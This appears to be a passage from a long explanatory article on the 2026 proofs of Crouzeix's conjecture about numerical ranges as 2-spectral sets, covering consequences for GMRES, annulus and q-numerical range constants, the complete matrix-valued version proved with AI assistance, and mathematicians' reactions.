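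To Wick, a second proof within eight days suggests that the conjecture may have been "ripe", meaning that the necessary mathematics was already available and only the right combination was missing. Neither proof uses a tool that specialists lacked in 2017, which supports this view. However, both groups used versions of a model that OpenAI had released on 9 July, so the close dates may be due to the model's release as much as to the state of the problem.

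## What follows from the constant 2

The theorem turns an error estimate for an ordinary function into one for matrices. Suppose f(A) is expensive to compute, and s is a polynomial or rational function close to f on W(A). The difference f − s is itself holomorphic near W(A), so

‖f(A) − s(A)‖ ≤ 2 · max { |f(z) − s(z)| : z in W(A) }.

If s differs from f by at most 10⁻⁶ on W(A), then s(A) differs from f(A) by at most 2·10⁻⁶. With the 2017 constant, 1 + √2, the bound was about 2.414·10⁻⁶. The new bound is about 17 percent smaller, but the theorem doesn't make any algorithm faster, since s(A) is the same matrix as before and takes just as long to compute.

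The true error is often much smaller than either guarantee. For example, we can approximate e^T, where T is the matrix with rows (0.6, 1.6) and (0, −0.6), by using the power series of the exponential function up to degree 9. The series' error for e^z on W(T) is largest at z = 1, where it is about 3.0·10⁻⁷, so the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 6.1·10⁻⁷ for the matrix. The actual error is below 2·10⁻⁹, because T² = 0.36·I makes the high powers of T small.

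### GMRES and rational Krylov methods

GMRES is an iterative method for solving a linear system Ax = b when A is too large to factorise. It starts from a guess x₀ with residual r₀ = b − Ax₀. After k steps it has considered every vector x₀ + q(A)r₀, where q is a polynomial of degree below k, and it keeps the one with the shortest residual. That residual is

r₀ − Aq(A)r₀ = p(A)r₀, where p(z) = 1 − zq(z).

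As q varies, p runs through all polynomials of degree at most k with p(0) = 1. The theorem therefore gives

‖rₖ‖ / ‖r₀‖ ≤ 2 · min max { |p(z)| : z in W(A) },

where the minimum is over those polynomials.

*q-Numerical Ranges and Spectral Sets* (O'Loughlin and Rani, 2026) gives the example of the matrix A with rows (3, 1) and (0, 5). Its numerical range is an ellipse centred at 4 that extends √5/2, about 1.12, on either side along the real axis. The best polynomial for the first step is 1 − z/4, which is at most 0.28 in absolute value on the ellipse. Multiplying by the constant 2 shows that one step leaves at most 56 percent of the residual. The constant 2 was already known to hold here because the matrix is 2-by-2. Computing ‖I − A/4‖ directly gives a tighter bound of about 40 percent.

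The constant multiplies the whole bound once, regardless of the number of steps. If the rest of the bound halves at every step, lowering the constant from 2.414 to 2 means the bound reaches a given tolerance about a quarter of a step earlier. If the rest of the bound falls by only 10 percent per step, the difference is just under two steps. A program running GMRES can monitor the residual itself, so it would stop at the same step with either constant.

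Rational Krylov methods approximate a vector f(A)b, such as the state of a linear system at a later time. They build a small space from vectors r(A)b, where r is a rational function with prescribed poles, project A onto that space, and apply f to the resulting small matrix. The method is exact when f is one of the functions r. For any other f, the error has two parts, one from applying f − r to A and one from applying it to the small matrix. The numerical range of the small matrix lies inside W(A), so each part is at most 2‖b‖ max |f − r| over W(A). *Update to: Spectral sets* (Crouzeix and Greenbaum, 2026) therefore gives the factor 4 for the rational Arnoldi algorithm, a standard method of this kind. The 2017 constant gives 4.83.

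### Operators on infinite-dimensional spaces

A finite matrix always has a closed numerical range, but an operator on an infinite-dimensional space may not. For example, multiplication by t on the square-integrable functions on [0, 1] has the open interval (0, 1) as its numerical range. This operator has no eigenvalues. The spectrum, the set of numbers λ for which A − λI has no bounded inverse, takes their place, and it is the closed interval [0, 1]. For operators, the spectral set in the theorem is therefore the closure of W(A), which always contains the spectrum.

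For polynomials, the bound follows directly from the matrix theorem. *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* extends the bound to a general f using Runge's theorem, which provides polynomials that converge to f uniformly on a slightly larger convex region. By Cauchy's integral formula, these polynomials, applied to A, converge to f(A) in norm.

Jin also proves a version of the bound up to compact operators, which are the limits of finite-rank operators. The distance from f(A) to the nearest compact operator is at most twice the largest |f| on the essential numerical range, the set of points that lie in the closure of W(A + K) for every compact operator K. This set can be much smaller than W(A), for instance when a few exceptional directions account for most of W(A).

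### The quantum annulus

The proofs also gave sharp constants for regions other than the numerical range. The best-known such region is the annulus between the circles of radius 1/R and R around 0, where R > 1. The quantum annulus is the class of operators A with ‖A‖ ≤ R and ‖A⁻¹‖ ≤ R. Such an operator changes the length of any vector by a factor between 1/R and R, and its spectrum lies in the closed annulus. The problem is to find the smallest K for which the annulus is a K-spectral set for every such operator. Because the annulus has a hole, f may have a pole at 0, so f(A) can combine powers of A and A⁻¹. If f(A) contains only powers of A, or only powers of A⁻¹, von Neumann's inequality gives the constant 1.

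Crouzeix (2025), in *Spectral estimates in the quantum annulus and in the numerical annulus*, traces the bounds back to Allen Shields, whose 1974 estimate was

K ≤ 2 + √((R² + 1)/(R² − 1)).

This is about 5.2 at R = 1.1 and grows without limit as R approaches 1. Crouzeix and Greenbaum later proved a bound of 1 + √2 for every R, and in December 2025 Crouzeix lowered it for matrices to 1 + √(1 + 2/(R² + 1)), which is 2.38 at R = 1.1 and 2.01 at R = 10. Georgios Tsikalas had shown in 2022 that no constant below 2 is possible. In January 2026, *Spectral constants for the quantum annulus* by Pal, Pascoe and Tomar still described the exact value as an open problem.

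The constant is 2 for every R. In *A general framework for universal bounds on the analytic functional calculus*, Putinar and Tsikalas (2026) credit the proof both to Jin and to Lorist and Schwenninger. Jin gives the full proof in the fourth version of the preprint. Lorist and Schwenninger obtain the result in a remark, as a direct consequence of the abstract form of their theorem.

Jin's argument needs one change to the boundary weights P(σ). On the inner circle these weights need not be positive semidefinite, because the annulus is not convex there. Since ‖A⁻¹‖ ≤ R, adding (R/2π)·I to each of them makes them positive semidefinite. Since ‖A‖ ≤ R, the weights on the outer circle stay positive semidefinite when (1/(2πR))·I is subtracted from each. The inner circle has length 2π/R and the outer one 2πR, so the additions and subtractions each total I, and the total mass is still 2I.

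The change also does not affect the average of f, because it adds the mean of f over the inner circle and subtracts the mean over the outer one, and these means are equal by Cauchy's theorem. The double-layer identity therefore still gives f(A) plus a companion term, and the completion theorem gives ‖f(A)‖ ≤ 2.

A ring of 2n basis vectors shows that 2 cannot be lowered. Let W send each basis vector to a multiple of the next one round the ring, with factor R for the first n steps and 1/R for the remaining n. Then W and W⁻¹ both have norm R. From the starting vector, n steps forwards and n steps backwards lead to the same opposite vector, and both routes multiply the length by Rⁿ. For the function

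g(z) = R⁻ⁿ(zⁿ + z⁻ⁿ),

the two contributions add up, so ‖g(W)‖ is at least 2. On the annulus |g| is at most 1 + R⁻²ⁿ. At R = 2 the ratio is at least 1.6 for the 2-by-2 matrix and 1.97 for the 6-by-6 matrix, and it tends to 2 as n grows.

If the added and subtracted amounts do not cancel, the total mass becomes mI for some other number m. Jin's general theorem gives the bound m whenever m is at least 2. For example, it gives this bound on the unit disk for matrices A whose powers satisfy Aᵏ = mPUᵏ for k ≥ 1, where U is a unitary operator on a larger space and P projects back onto the original one. Okubo and Ando had proved this case in 1975. The matrix mJ, where J has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), attains the bound with f(z) = z, so the theorem is sharp for every m ≥ 2.

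### Scaled q-numerical ranges

One gets a point of W(A) by using the same unit vector x on both sides of A. The q-numerical range allows two different unit vectors with a fixed inner product q, where 0 < |q| ≤ 1:

W_q(A) = { y*Ax : ‖x‖ = ‖y‖ = 1, y*x = q }.

The q-numerical range of the identity matrix is the single point q, so it does not contain the eigenvalue 1 unless q = 1. Dividing by q corrects this and gives the scaled q-numerical range Ω_q(A), which equals W(A) at q = 1. As |q| decreases, the region grows, so one can expect a smaller constant.

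O'Loughlin and Rani proposed the exact constant in the first version of their paper, before anyone had proved Crouzeix's conjecture:

max { 1, 2|q| / (1 + √(1 − |q|²)) }.

This bound equals 2 at |q| = 1, falls to about 1.45 at |q| = 0.95, and is 1 for |q| ≤ 0.8. The older general bound was 1 + √2, since Ω_q(A) contains W(A). O'Loughlin and Rani had improved the older bound by an amount that depended on q and on how far A was from being normal.

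In *Sharp Spectral Constants for Scaled q-Numerical Ranges* (2026), Aouichaoui and O'Loughlin proved the proposed value. Let γ = (1 + √(1 − |q|²))/|q|. They showed that Ω_q(A) is exactly the union of the numerical ranges W(S⁻¹AS) over all invertible matrices S with ‖S‖ ‖S⁻¹‖ ≤ γ. Now suppose that the best constant K for A on this region is greater than 1. Some function f with |f| ≤ 1 on the region then satisfies f(A)x = Ky for two perpendicular unit vectors x and y. Choose S to multiply x by √γ, divide y by √γ and leave everything perpendicular to both unchanged. Then

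f(S⁻¹AS)x = S⁻¹f(A)Sx = γKy.

The numerical range of S⁻¹AS lies in Ω_q(A), where |f| ≤ 1, so Crouzeix's inequality gives γK ≤ 2. Therefore K ≤ 2/γ, which is the second expression in the formula. The full proof uses slightly smaller values of γ, to keep the numerical range strictly inside the region, and then takes a limit. The constant cannot be lower than 2/γ, because for the matrix 2J the farthest point of Ω_q is at distance γ from 0, and ‖2J‖ = 2.

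The fourth version of Jin's paper contains the same theorem, with a similar proof that stretches a single direction. Aouichaoui and O'Loughlin write that Jin added it while they were finishing their manuscript, and O'Loughlin and Rani describe the two proofs as independent. Aouichaoui and O'Loughlin's method is more general because it can start from any rule that assigns a C-spectral set to every matrix, not just the numerical range.

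The extra parameter can improve a GMRES bound by as much as the new constant did. For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 5), O'Loughlin and Rani take q = √3/2. The ellipse then reaches 1.58 to either side of 4, up from 1.12, but the constant drops from 2 to 1.155. The bound on the residual after one step falls from 56 to 46 percent of the initial residual. Taking q = 0.8 gives 44 percent, the lowest this method can reach for the first step with this matrix.

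### Intersections of two disks

The annulus is the intersection of a disk with the exterior of a smaller disk. The more general problem allows any two "disks" of the Riemann sphere, which may be ordinary disks, half-planes or exteriors of disks. Each must be a 1-spectral set for A. For the disk of radius R₁ around ω this means ‖A − ωI‖ ≤ R₁, and for the exterior of that disk it means ‖(A − ωI)⁻¹‖ ≤ 1/R₁.

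Badea, Beckermann and Crouzeix had proved that the intersection is a K-spectral set with K = 2 + 2/√3, about 3.15. Jin proved in the fourth version that the sharp constant for all such pairs together is 2. A Möbius map, a function of the form (az + b)/(cz + d), takes disks of the sphere to disks of the sphere. If the boundary circles do not meet and neither disk contains the other, such a map can turn the intersection into an annulus. If the circles cross, it can turn the intersection into a convex region that contains the numerical range of the transformed operator, so Crouzeix's inequality applies. Circles that touch are a limiting case. Crouzeix and Greenbaum gave the same result in September, using the same reduction.

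When the circles do not meet, the ring-shaped matrices show that 2 is the best constant for each individual pair. When they cross, the best constant depends on the angle at the corners of the lens-shaped intersection. Zeng (2026), in *Fixed Convex-Lens Spectral Constants*, determined it for a special class of operators, and Putinar and Tsikalas settled the right-angled case in November. For a right angle the constant is √2, as Crouzeix had suspected from numerical experiments with 4-by-4 matrices. This also answers part of a question that Jin had listed as open. For a smaller angle θ, in degrees, they proved that the constant lies between

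2^(1 − θ/180) and √(4 − θ/45).

At 60 degrees, the bounds are 1.587 and 1.633. The same bounds hold for operators whose numerical range lies in an infinite sector with angle θ. These operators include some unbounded ones, such as those in diffusion equations with complex coefficients.

Jin proved that for every fixed ellipse, the best constant for all operators with numerical range inside it is exactly 2. For the ellipse W(T), the 2024 method of Malman and colleagues gave an upper bound of 2.07. T itself has a ratio of 1.8. Up to scaling and a change of orthonormal basis, it is the first in a sequence of matrices that Jin builds from the ring construction. The second matrix has size 4 and a ratio of at least 1.976, and the third has size 6 and a ratio of at least 1.997. The ratios tend to 2 but never reach it.

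### What the September update changes

Crouzeix and Greenbaum revised every constant in their 2019 paper by allowing a general total mass in the lemma from Lorist and Schwenninger's proof. In the table, w(A) is the numerical radius, the largest absolute value of any point in the closure of W(A).

| Region and assumption | 2019 bound | 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|
| Annulus, ‖A‖ and ‖A⁻¹‖ below R | 2.41 | 2 |
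| Convex region containing W(A), with one disk removed | 6.46 | between 2 and 4 |
| Annulus, w(A) and w(A⁻¹) below R | 6 to 6.16 | 4 |

The removed disk matters most for GMRES. If W(A) contains 0, the GMRES bound from W(A) is useless, because p(0) = 1 makes the maximum of |p| on W(A) at least 1. But A has no eigenvalue closer to 0 than 1/w(A⁻¹), so one can cut a disk of nearly that radius around 0 out of W(A). If 0 is close enough to the edge of W(A), the disk cuts through the edge and the remaining region does not surround 0. Some polynomial with p(0) = 1 then satisfies |p| < 1 on the whole region.

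Making the weights positive along the cut raises the total mass above 2 by an amount proportional to the cut's length. The total is 4 for a cut along a full circle inside W(A) and 3 for a cut along half the circle. The 2019 bound was 6.46 no matter how small the cut was.

The update also covers the removal of several disks. *K-Spectral Sets*, a 2023 paper, had already bounded the constant for this case. When two disks are removed, each of radius 1/‖(A − ξI)⁻¹‖, where ξ is that disk's centre, the 2023 formula gives a bound of 6.74, and the update lowers it to 4. With the larger radius 1/w((A − ξI)⁻¹), the bound falls from 10.48 to 6.

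The new theorem does not improve on the elementary bound, obtained by integrating ‖(σI − A)⁻¹‖ along the boundary of a region, if (σI − A)⁻¹ is close to a matrix of rank one all along the boundary and has a numerical range that is nearly a disk around 0. The theorem then gives roughly 2 plus the elementary bound. Crouzeix and Greenbaum note that this can happen over large regions for matrices that are far from normal.

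### Constants still unknown

The numerical annulus is the class of operators with w(A) ≤ R and w(A⁻¹) ≤ R, and its best constant lies between 2 and 4. The lower bound holds because the class contains the quantum annulus. Jin proved the upper bound for matrices, and Crouzeix and Greenbaum's version also covers operators. Crouzeix's estimate of December 2025 was 2 + √(4 + 2/(R² + 1)), which is above 4 for every R. The 4 comes from the inner circle, where the weaker assumption on A⁻¹ requires an addition twice as large as before, and there is nothing to subtract on the outer circle. No known example has been proved to require a constant this large.

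A similar question arises for a disk with N separate circular holes. If c is the centre of the outer disk, ‖A − cI‖ is at most that disk's radius, and each hole gives a corresponding bound on the norm of an inverse. One can subtract I in total on the outer circle but has to add I for each hole, so the mass is 2 − 1 + N and Jin's bound for matrices is N + 1. *Spectral Estimates over Multiply Connected Domains* (Tsikalas, July 2026) had obtained N + 1 only as a limit, for small holes far apart. The bound of 2 for one hole is sharp, but nobody has found a lower bound that matches the 3 for two holes.

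The exact constant is also unknown for lenses whose angle is not 90 degrees. For angles below 90 degrees, the upper and lower bounds differ by at most about 3 percent. Putinar and Tsikalas proved that their method, which uses one auxiliary space of functions for all operators in the class, cannot lower the upper bound. Jin also lists intersections of three or more disks and the polyannulus as open cases. The polyannulus is a product of several annuli, and f there depends on several commuting operators.

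## The stronger statement for matrix-valued functions

Crouzeix's conjecture has a stronger form, the complete version, in which a matrix F of polynomials takes the place of the single polynomial p. If F(z) has entries fᵢⱼ(z), then F(A) is the larger matrix with blocks fᵢⱼ(A). The complete version says that every square matrix A and every such F, of any size, satisfy

‖F(A)‖ ≤ 2 · max { ‖F(z)‖ : z in W(A) }.

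For each number z, F(z) is a matrix of numbers, and ‖F(z)‖ is its operator norm. When F has one entry, the inequality is the one Jin proved in July 2026. Crouzeix conjectured the complete version in 2007 and proved it with the constant 11.08 in place of 2. OpenAI proved it with the constant 2 in September 2026.

Applying Jin's theorem to each entry separately does not prove the complete version, because for an m-by-m F it gives only the constant 2m instead of 2. For example, let F be the column with entries (1 + z)/2 and (1 − z)/2, and let T be the matrix with rows (0.6, 1.6) and (0, −0.6). The column F(z) has length √((1 + |z|²)/2), which is at most 1 on the ellipse W(T), so the complete version bounds the norm of F(T) by 2. Each entry has maximum modulus 1 on the ellipse, so Jin's theorem bounds each block of F(T) by 2, which gives only √8, about 2.83, for the whole column. The actual norm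 is about 1.46, because F(T)*F(T) = (I + T*T)/2.

### What the bound says about A itself

The complete version can also be stated in terms of changes of basis A → SAS⁻¹, without mentioning a function. By a theorem of Vern Paulsen, which Putinar and Tsikalas restate, W(A) is a complete 2-spectral set for A exactly when there is an S with ‖S‖ ‖S⁻¹‖ ≤ 2 such that W(A) is a complete 1-spectral set for SAS⁻¹.

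For 2J, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), we can take S to be diagonal with entries 1 and 2. Then S(2J)S⁻¹ = J, which has norm 1, so von Neumann's inequality applies to J on the unit disk with constant 1. Undoing the change of basis multiplies the norm by at most ‖S‖ ‖S⁻¹‖ = 2. Equivalently, if we measure the length of x by ‖Sx‖, 2J lengthens no vector, and this length differs from the ordinary one by a factor of at most 2.

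Diagonalising a matrix is also a similarity, but it can require a larger ‖S‖ ‖S⁻¹‖. For T, the smallest value for any diagonalisation is 3. The complete theorem provides a similarity with ‖S‖ ‖S⁻¹‖ at most 2, although the new matrix need not be diagonal.

The same S works for every function, which a bound on each function separately does not guarantee. Gilles Pisier constructed an operator on an infinite-dimensional space for which the unit disk is a K-spectral set but not a complete K′-spectral set for any K′. This cannot happen for numerical ranges, because Crouzeix and Palencia had already lowered the upper bound on the complete constant to 1 + √2. After both summer proofs, it was still unknown whether the constant was 2.

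### Why the summer proofs do not cover it

The lemma of Lorist and Schwenninger needs the error terms Eₙ to commute with f(A). They always do for scalar-valued functions, but may not for matrix-valued ones. Let F(z) have rows (0, z) and (0, 0), and take the interior of W(T) as the region. Then F(T) has T in its upper right block and zeros elsewhere, while E₁ has T/9 in its lower left block. Since T² = 0.36·I, the product F(T)E₁ has 0.04·I in the upper left block, and E₁F(T) has it in the lower right. The proof therefore fails for this F, although the inequality still holds because ‖F(T)‖ = ‖T‖ = 1.8.

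Jin's sampling step also has a problem when F is matrix-valued. In the scalar case, it samples at half the conjugate of each eigenvalue f(βᵢ), but F(βᵢ) is a matrix and doesn't give a single point to sample at. Lorist and Schwenninger point out that neither proof directly gives the complete version.

### Matrices of size three

Before 2026, mathematicians had proved the bound with complete constant 2 for 2-by-2 matrices and for weighted shift matrices. Crouzeix and Greenbaum gave a new proof for weighted shift matrices in 2025. The August 2026 preprint *The Complete Crouzeix Conjecture in Dimension Three and the Clouâtre-Ostermann-Ransford conjecture*, by Per Åhag, Rafał Czyż and Jani Virtanen, proves the bound for all 3-by-3 matrices.

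Åhag and colleagues first treated columns and rows. If |f₁|² + … + |f_q|² ≤ 1 on W(A), then the column with blocks f₁(A), …, f_q(A) has norm at most 2, and so does the row. The blocks commute with one another because they are ordinary functions of A, which let the team adapt Jin's sampling step to several functions at once.

To get from columns to general F, suppose that some n-by-n matrix A violates the complete inequality for m-by-m functions, and choose F to maximize ‖F(A)‖ among such functions with ‖F‖ ≤ 1. Let ξ be a unit vector that F(A) stretches most, and let η be the unit vector in the direction of F(A)ξ. Then ξ consists of m vectors x₁, …, xₘ with n entries each, and η likewise of y₁, …, yₘ. Since F is optimal, a perturbation argument shows that every xⱼ is perpendicular to every yᵢ.

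This cannot happen in three or fewer dimensions. The vectors xⱼ and the vectors yᵢ span perpendicular spaces, so when n ≤ 3 at least one of these spaces is a line. If all the xⱼ are multiples of one vector, F(A)ξ comes from a column of ordinary functions applied to that vector, and the column bound limits its length to 2. If the yᵢ lie on a line, the row bound gives the same limit. In four dimensions each space could be a plane, so the argument no longer applies. But it shows that a 4-by-4 counterexample would have had to violate the stronger statement already for some 2-by-2 F, which narrowed the search considerably.

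### The Clouâtre–Ostermann–Ransford conjecture

In 2023, Raphaël Clouâtre, Maëva Ostermann and Thomas Ransford asked how much of Crouzeix's conjecture depends on numerical ranges. Their version starts with an algebra of continuous functions on a compact set X and two rules, θ and α. θ assigns a matrix to each function, preserves sums and products, and sends the constant function 1 to the identity matrix I. α assigns a partner function to each function and is antilinear, meaning it preserves sums but turns a constant factor c into its conjugate. In Crouzeix's setting, θ(f) is f(A) and α(f) is the function g in the companion term g(A)*.

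They conjectured that if α(1) = 1, |α(f)| ≤ max |f| and

‖θ(f) + θ(α(f))*‖ ≤ 2 max |f|

for every f, then ‖θ(f)‖ ≤ 2 max |f|. This made precise the question that Ransford and Schwenninger had raised in 2017.

Catalin Badea, Ryan O'Loughlin and Jani Virtanen proved the conjecture in *On the abstract approach to spectral constants*, dated 1 September 2026. This setting has no boundary curve and so no positive semidefinite weight, but the assumptions can be used instead. Let Φ(f) be half the sum in the inequality above. For a unit vector x, the map from f to x*Φ(f)x sends 1 to 1, and its value has absolute value at most max |f|. Any linear map with these two properties is an average of f over X with nonnegative weights. So if f has a nonnegative real part, so does Φ(f). Jin's H(w) and the Lorist–Schwenninger lemma then complete the proof. It requires α only to be bounded, not to satisfy |α(f)|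 ≤ max |f|, and it works for operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

The paper has no statement on the use of AI, though the lemma it relies on originated in sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. The paper still lists the complete version of Crouzeix's conjecture as open.

There was some reason to doubt the complete Crouzeix conjecture. Clouâtre and colleagues had also formulated a complete version of their own conjecture, for algebras whose elements need not commute, and Åhag and colleagues disproved it. In their example, θ maps a three-dimensional algebra of 3-by-3 matrices to 2-by-2 matrices, and its norm lies between 2.002 and 2.27. Polynomials in a single matrix always commute, so the example does not contradict the complete Crouzeix conjecture, but it does rule out deriving that conjecture from the more general one.

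### OpenAI's two proofs

OpenAI proved the complete version for matrices of every size in two manuscripts, dated 23 and 26 September 2026. It published them on 6 October with hundreds of others. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) reports that the release began with 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 families of problems.

The manuscript of 23 September, *The complete Crouzeix theorem*, constructs a similarity. Take a smooth convex region Ω around W(A) and a conformal map f from Ω onto the unit disk. The theorem provides an S with ‖S‖ ‖S⁻¹‖ ≤ 2 for which Sf(A)S⁻¹ has norm at most 1. Every function on Ω is a function of f, so the matrix-valued form of von Neumann's inequality then gives the complete bound 2. Finding S amounts to finding a Hermitian matrix M with

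I ⪯ M ⪯ 4I and f(A)*M f(A) ⪯ M,

because one can then take S to be the square root of M. For 2J and the unit disk, the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4 works. The search for the best M is a semidefinite program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and its dual leads to a matrix-valued function that attains the smallest possible factor.

The manuscript of 26 September, *A direct proof of the complete Crouzeix inequality*, bounds ‖F(A)‖ without constructing S. The idea is easiest to see when F has numbers as values. Scale F so that |F| ≤ 1 on Ω, put κ = ‖F(A)‖, and choose unit vectors x and y with F(A)x = κy and F(A)*y = κx. The proof expands functions in the Faber polynomials Φ₀ = 1, Φ₁, Φ₂, … of Ω, which for the unit disk are just the powers of z. It compares three sums:

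X = 2|x*x|² + |x*Φ₁(A)x|² + |x*Φ₂(A)x|² + …

Y = 2|y*y|² + |y*Φ₁(A)y|² + |y*Φ₂(A)y|² + …

Z = |y*x|² + |y*Φ₁(A)x|² + |y*Φ₂(A)x|² + …

The boundary weights P(σ) connect them. Since P(σ) is positive semidefinite, |y*P(σ)x|² is at most the product of x*P(σ)x and y*P(σ)y, and so at most half the sum of their squares. With a suitable parametrisation of the boundary, the matrices Φₙ(A) are the Fourier coefficients of the weights, up to a positive factor at each point. Integrating the inequality around the curve gives

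Z ≤ X + Y.

The choice of x and y gives bounds in the other direction. Because κx* = y*F(A), every function G satisfies

κ x*G(A)x = y*F(A)G(A)x,

and in the same way κ y*G(A)y = y*G(A)F(A)x. The terms of X and Y therefore come from the expression behind Z, with FG or GF in place of G. An estimate for Faber series shows that multiplying by F costs at most a factor of 2 in these sums, so κ²X ≤ 2Z and κ²Y ≤ 2Z. Adding these gives

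κ²Z ≤ κ²(X + Y) ≤ 4Z,

and κ ≤ 2 follows unless Z = 0. But if Z were 0, then y*F(A)x, which equals κ, would be 0 as well. For 2J and F(z) = z, X and Y are both 2 and Z is 4, so every inequality here is an equality.

When F has matrix values, the terms in the sums become matrices, and the proof adds up the squares of all their entries. F is on the left of G in one product and on the right in the other. The proof never swaps them, so it does not need the commuting condition.

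OpenAI's repository also contains a 199-file Lean proof of the complete inequality for operators on any Hilbert space. Xie, who used Claude Fable 5.1 for the initial reading of the manuscripts, did not compile the code but recorded that the formal statement matches the full theorem.

### Later proofs and a consequence

Sam Looi of the California Institute of Technology gave a short proof for matrices of size up to three in a paper dated 31 October. Looi had completed a previous proof in early August and sent it to colleagues that month. The October paper cites both OpenAI proofs for the general case and has no statement on the use of AI.

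Looi uses the same dimension count as Åhag and colleagues but proves the column bound differently. Suppose that a column f satisfies |f₁|² + … + |f_q|² ≤ 1 but that the squared norm of the column of blocks fⱼ(A) is 4.1. Looi assigns each column a number, built from the errors in the double-layer calculus, and shows that for f this number is at most −0.1. Multiplying every entry of a column by every entry of f gives a longer column that still satisfies the inequality. If the original column's number is negative, the new one is at least twice as far below zero, so after ten such steps starting from f it is below −100. But Cauchy's formula gives a lower bound on the number that does not depend on the column's length, so enough steps lead to a contradiction.

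Putinar and Tsikalas turned OpenAI's direct proof into a general method in November. Their method replaces Faber series with any suitable space of functions that has the positivity that gave Z ≤ X + Y. If multiplying by a function bounded by 1 increases the norm in that space by a factor of at most M, the complete constant is at most √2·M. With Faber series M is √2, so the bound is 2, which is the complete Crouzeix theorem. For infinite strips they used another space and again obtained 2. This is a useful separate check because Crouzeix had considered the strip a natural candidate for the largest constant. Putinar and Tsikalas used ChatGPT for proofreading and a preliminary literature search, and Claude models for checking proofs, style and references.

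The complete theorem now holds with the constant 2 for functions F of every size and for bounded operators as well as matrices. It also gives a bound on the numerical radius w, the largest absolute value in the closure of the numerical range. Davidson, Paulsen and Woerdeman had shown that a complete constant C implies

w(F(A)) ≤ ½(C + 1/C) · max ‖F(z)‖.

With Crouzeix's 11.08 the factor was just under 5.6, and with 1 + √2 it was √2. It is now 5/4.

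### Which matrices attain 2

To prove that only disks allow the ratio 2 for ordinary functions, Jin first shows in *Rigidity at the Extremal Crouzeix Constant* that eigenvalues on the boundary of W(A) split off as separate blocks, so the main case has all of them inside. Equality in the Lorist–Schwenninger lemma then yields perpendicular unit vectors x and y and a function f with f(A)x = 2y and

P(σ)(y − f(σ)x) = 0

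at almost every boundary point σ. Along a curved piece of the boundary, this equation forces f to be a rational function. Jin then shows that the points where |f| = 1 are exactly the boundary of W(A), and that this boundary is a conic and finally a circle. The theorem explains an observation by Greenbaum and Overton, whose numerical searches kept finding disks whenever the ratio came out as 2.

A disk-shaped numerical range does not guarantee equality. The 4-by-4 matrix with 1s just above the diagonal and 0s elsewhere has a disk of radius 0.809 as its numerical range, but the best power of z gives a ratio of only 1.89. Changing the three 1s to √2, 1 and √2 makes the numerical range the unit disk, and the cube of the matrix then has norm 2. Åhag and colleagues proved that every case of equality for a polynomial has this form. After a shift that moves the disk's centre to 0, the polynomial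 is a multiple of a power of z, and A contains a matrix of this type as a separate block.

They also described the matrices for which the ratio of ‖f(A)‖ to the maximum of |f| on W(A) is close to 2. If |f| ≤ 1 on W(A) and ‖f(A)‖ is 1.9999, then f(A) lies within 0.08 of a matrix that has 2J as a separate block. A matrix with a basis of eigenvectors can reach the ratio 1.9999 only if the eigenvectors are nearly parallel, with ‖S‖ ‖S⁻¹‖ about 10 or more for every matrix S whose columns form such a basis.

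For matrix-valued functions, Åhag and colleagues determined when equality holds for matrices up to 3-by-3. The complete constant of such a matrix is 2 exactly when its constant for ordinary functions is 2, so equality again requires the numerical range to be a disk. Their proof depends on the dimension count and does not extend to 4-by-4 matrices.

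## How mathematicians responded

The debate about AI in mathematics began before Jin posted the proof. Three days earlier, on 24 July, Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices", according to Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math*. Much of the later debate is about AI mathematics in general. Fewer comments are about Jin's proof, and most of those come from people who had worked on the conjecture or checked the proof.

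### Hard, or only under-searched?

In the Washington University in St. Louis essay, Wick divides open problems into two kinds. Some need a theory that does not exist yet, so that somebody first has to invent new definitions or a whole framework. For others the ideas exist, and nobody has found the right combination. Wick thinks Crouzeix's conjecture was probably of the second kind, and lists the features that should make a problem suitable for a long automated search. The conjecture fits every item:

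| What Wick looks for | Crouzeix's conjecture |
|---|---|
| A sharp target | The constant 2 |
| Several different formulations | Dilations, changes of basis, averages over a boundary curve |
| Intermediate claims that are cheap to refute | m ≥ 0, which fails for some 3-by-3 matrices |
| Small models that expose bad ideas | 2-by-2 matrices such as J |
| Theory that is almost sufficient | The double-layer calculus and the bound 1 + √2 |
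| A known bottleneck | The companion term |
| A chance that one new inequality removes most of the difficulty | The inequality that the sampling step produces |

Before July, a specialist could have filled in the first six rows but could only have hoped for the seventh. Wick acknowledges that the fit is clear "in retrospect". A fairer test would be to score problems that are still open and then see which ones are solved. Wick proposes a similar exercise for teaching, in which an adviser would go through the list with a student choosing a topic and ask whether the problem looks "search-shaped".

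O'Loughlin also thinks the answer was close. In the China Newsweek report on 网易, O'Loughlin compares the proof to a ten-piece jigsaw puzzle with nine pieces already in place, and estimates that people would probably have finished it within five years without AI. O'Loughlin recalls that the roughly 300 participants at the August workshop in Quebec generally felt it would not have happened this summer without AI. Such estimates are probably optimistic, because the remaining work looks smaller to someone who has just read the solution.

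Lorist and Schwenninger think nearly all the facts in their proof were already present "in some sense" in Crouzeix's 2007 proof of the constant 11.08. Crouzeix's bound of 9.08 on the companion term holds for every power of f, so it is already the uniform bound that their lemma requires. Two things were missing from the 2007 proof: an explicit statement that the companion term is the adjoint of a function of A, which the commuting condition requires, and the use of the total mass of the weights to build an isometry.

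The ingredients were therefore available for nineteen years, during which specialists held a week-long workshop on the problem and ran large numerical searches. That supports Wick's diagnosis, but "ripe" cannot mean easy. O'Loughlin explains that the 2017 proof offered a promising approach that always gave a bound slightly above 2, and many researchers then concentrated on lowering that number. The solution came from combining the known quantities differently. A model can quickly try far more of the possible combinations than a person can.

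Wick also cites the second proof, which came eight days after the first, as evidence that the problem was within reach. Townsend took the timing as a sign that the new model, which both groups used, had crossed a threshold.

Later events give Townsend's reading some support. In August, two experts who had just watched a model help settle their own problem made predictions that proved too cautious within weeks. Schwenninger told ter Denge that another variant of the conjecture was still open and that AI would not yet be able to solve it. This was presumably the complete version, which OpenAI proved in a manuscript dated 23 September. O'Loughlin predicted that AI might solve one of the six open Millennium Prize problems within five to ten years. Mathematicians solved one in early September with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Scientific American reported.

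### Credit for the decisive step

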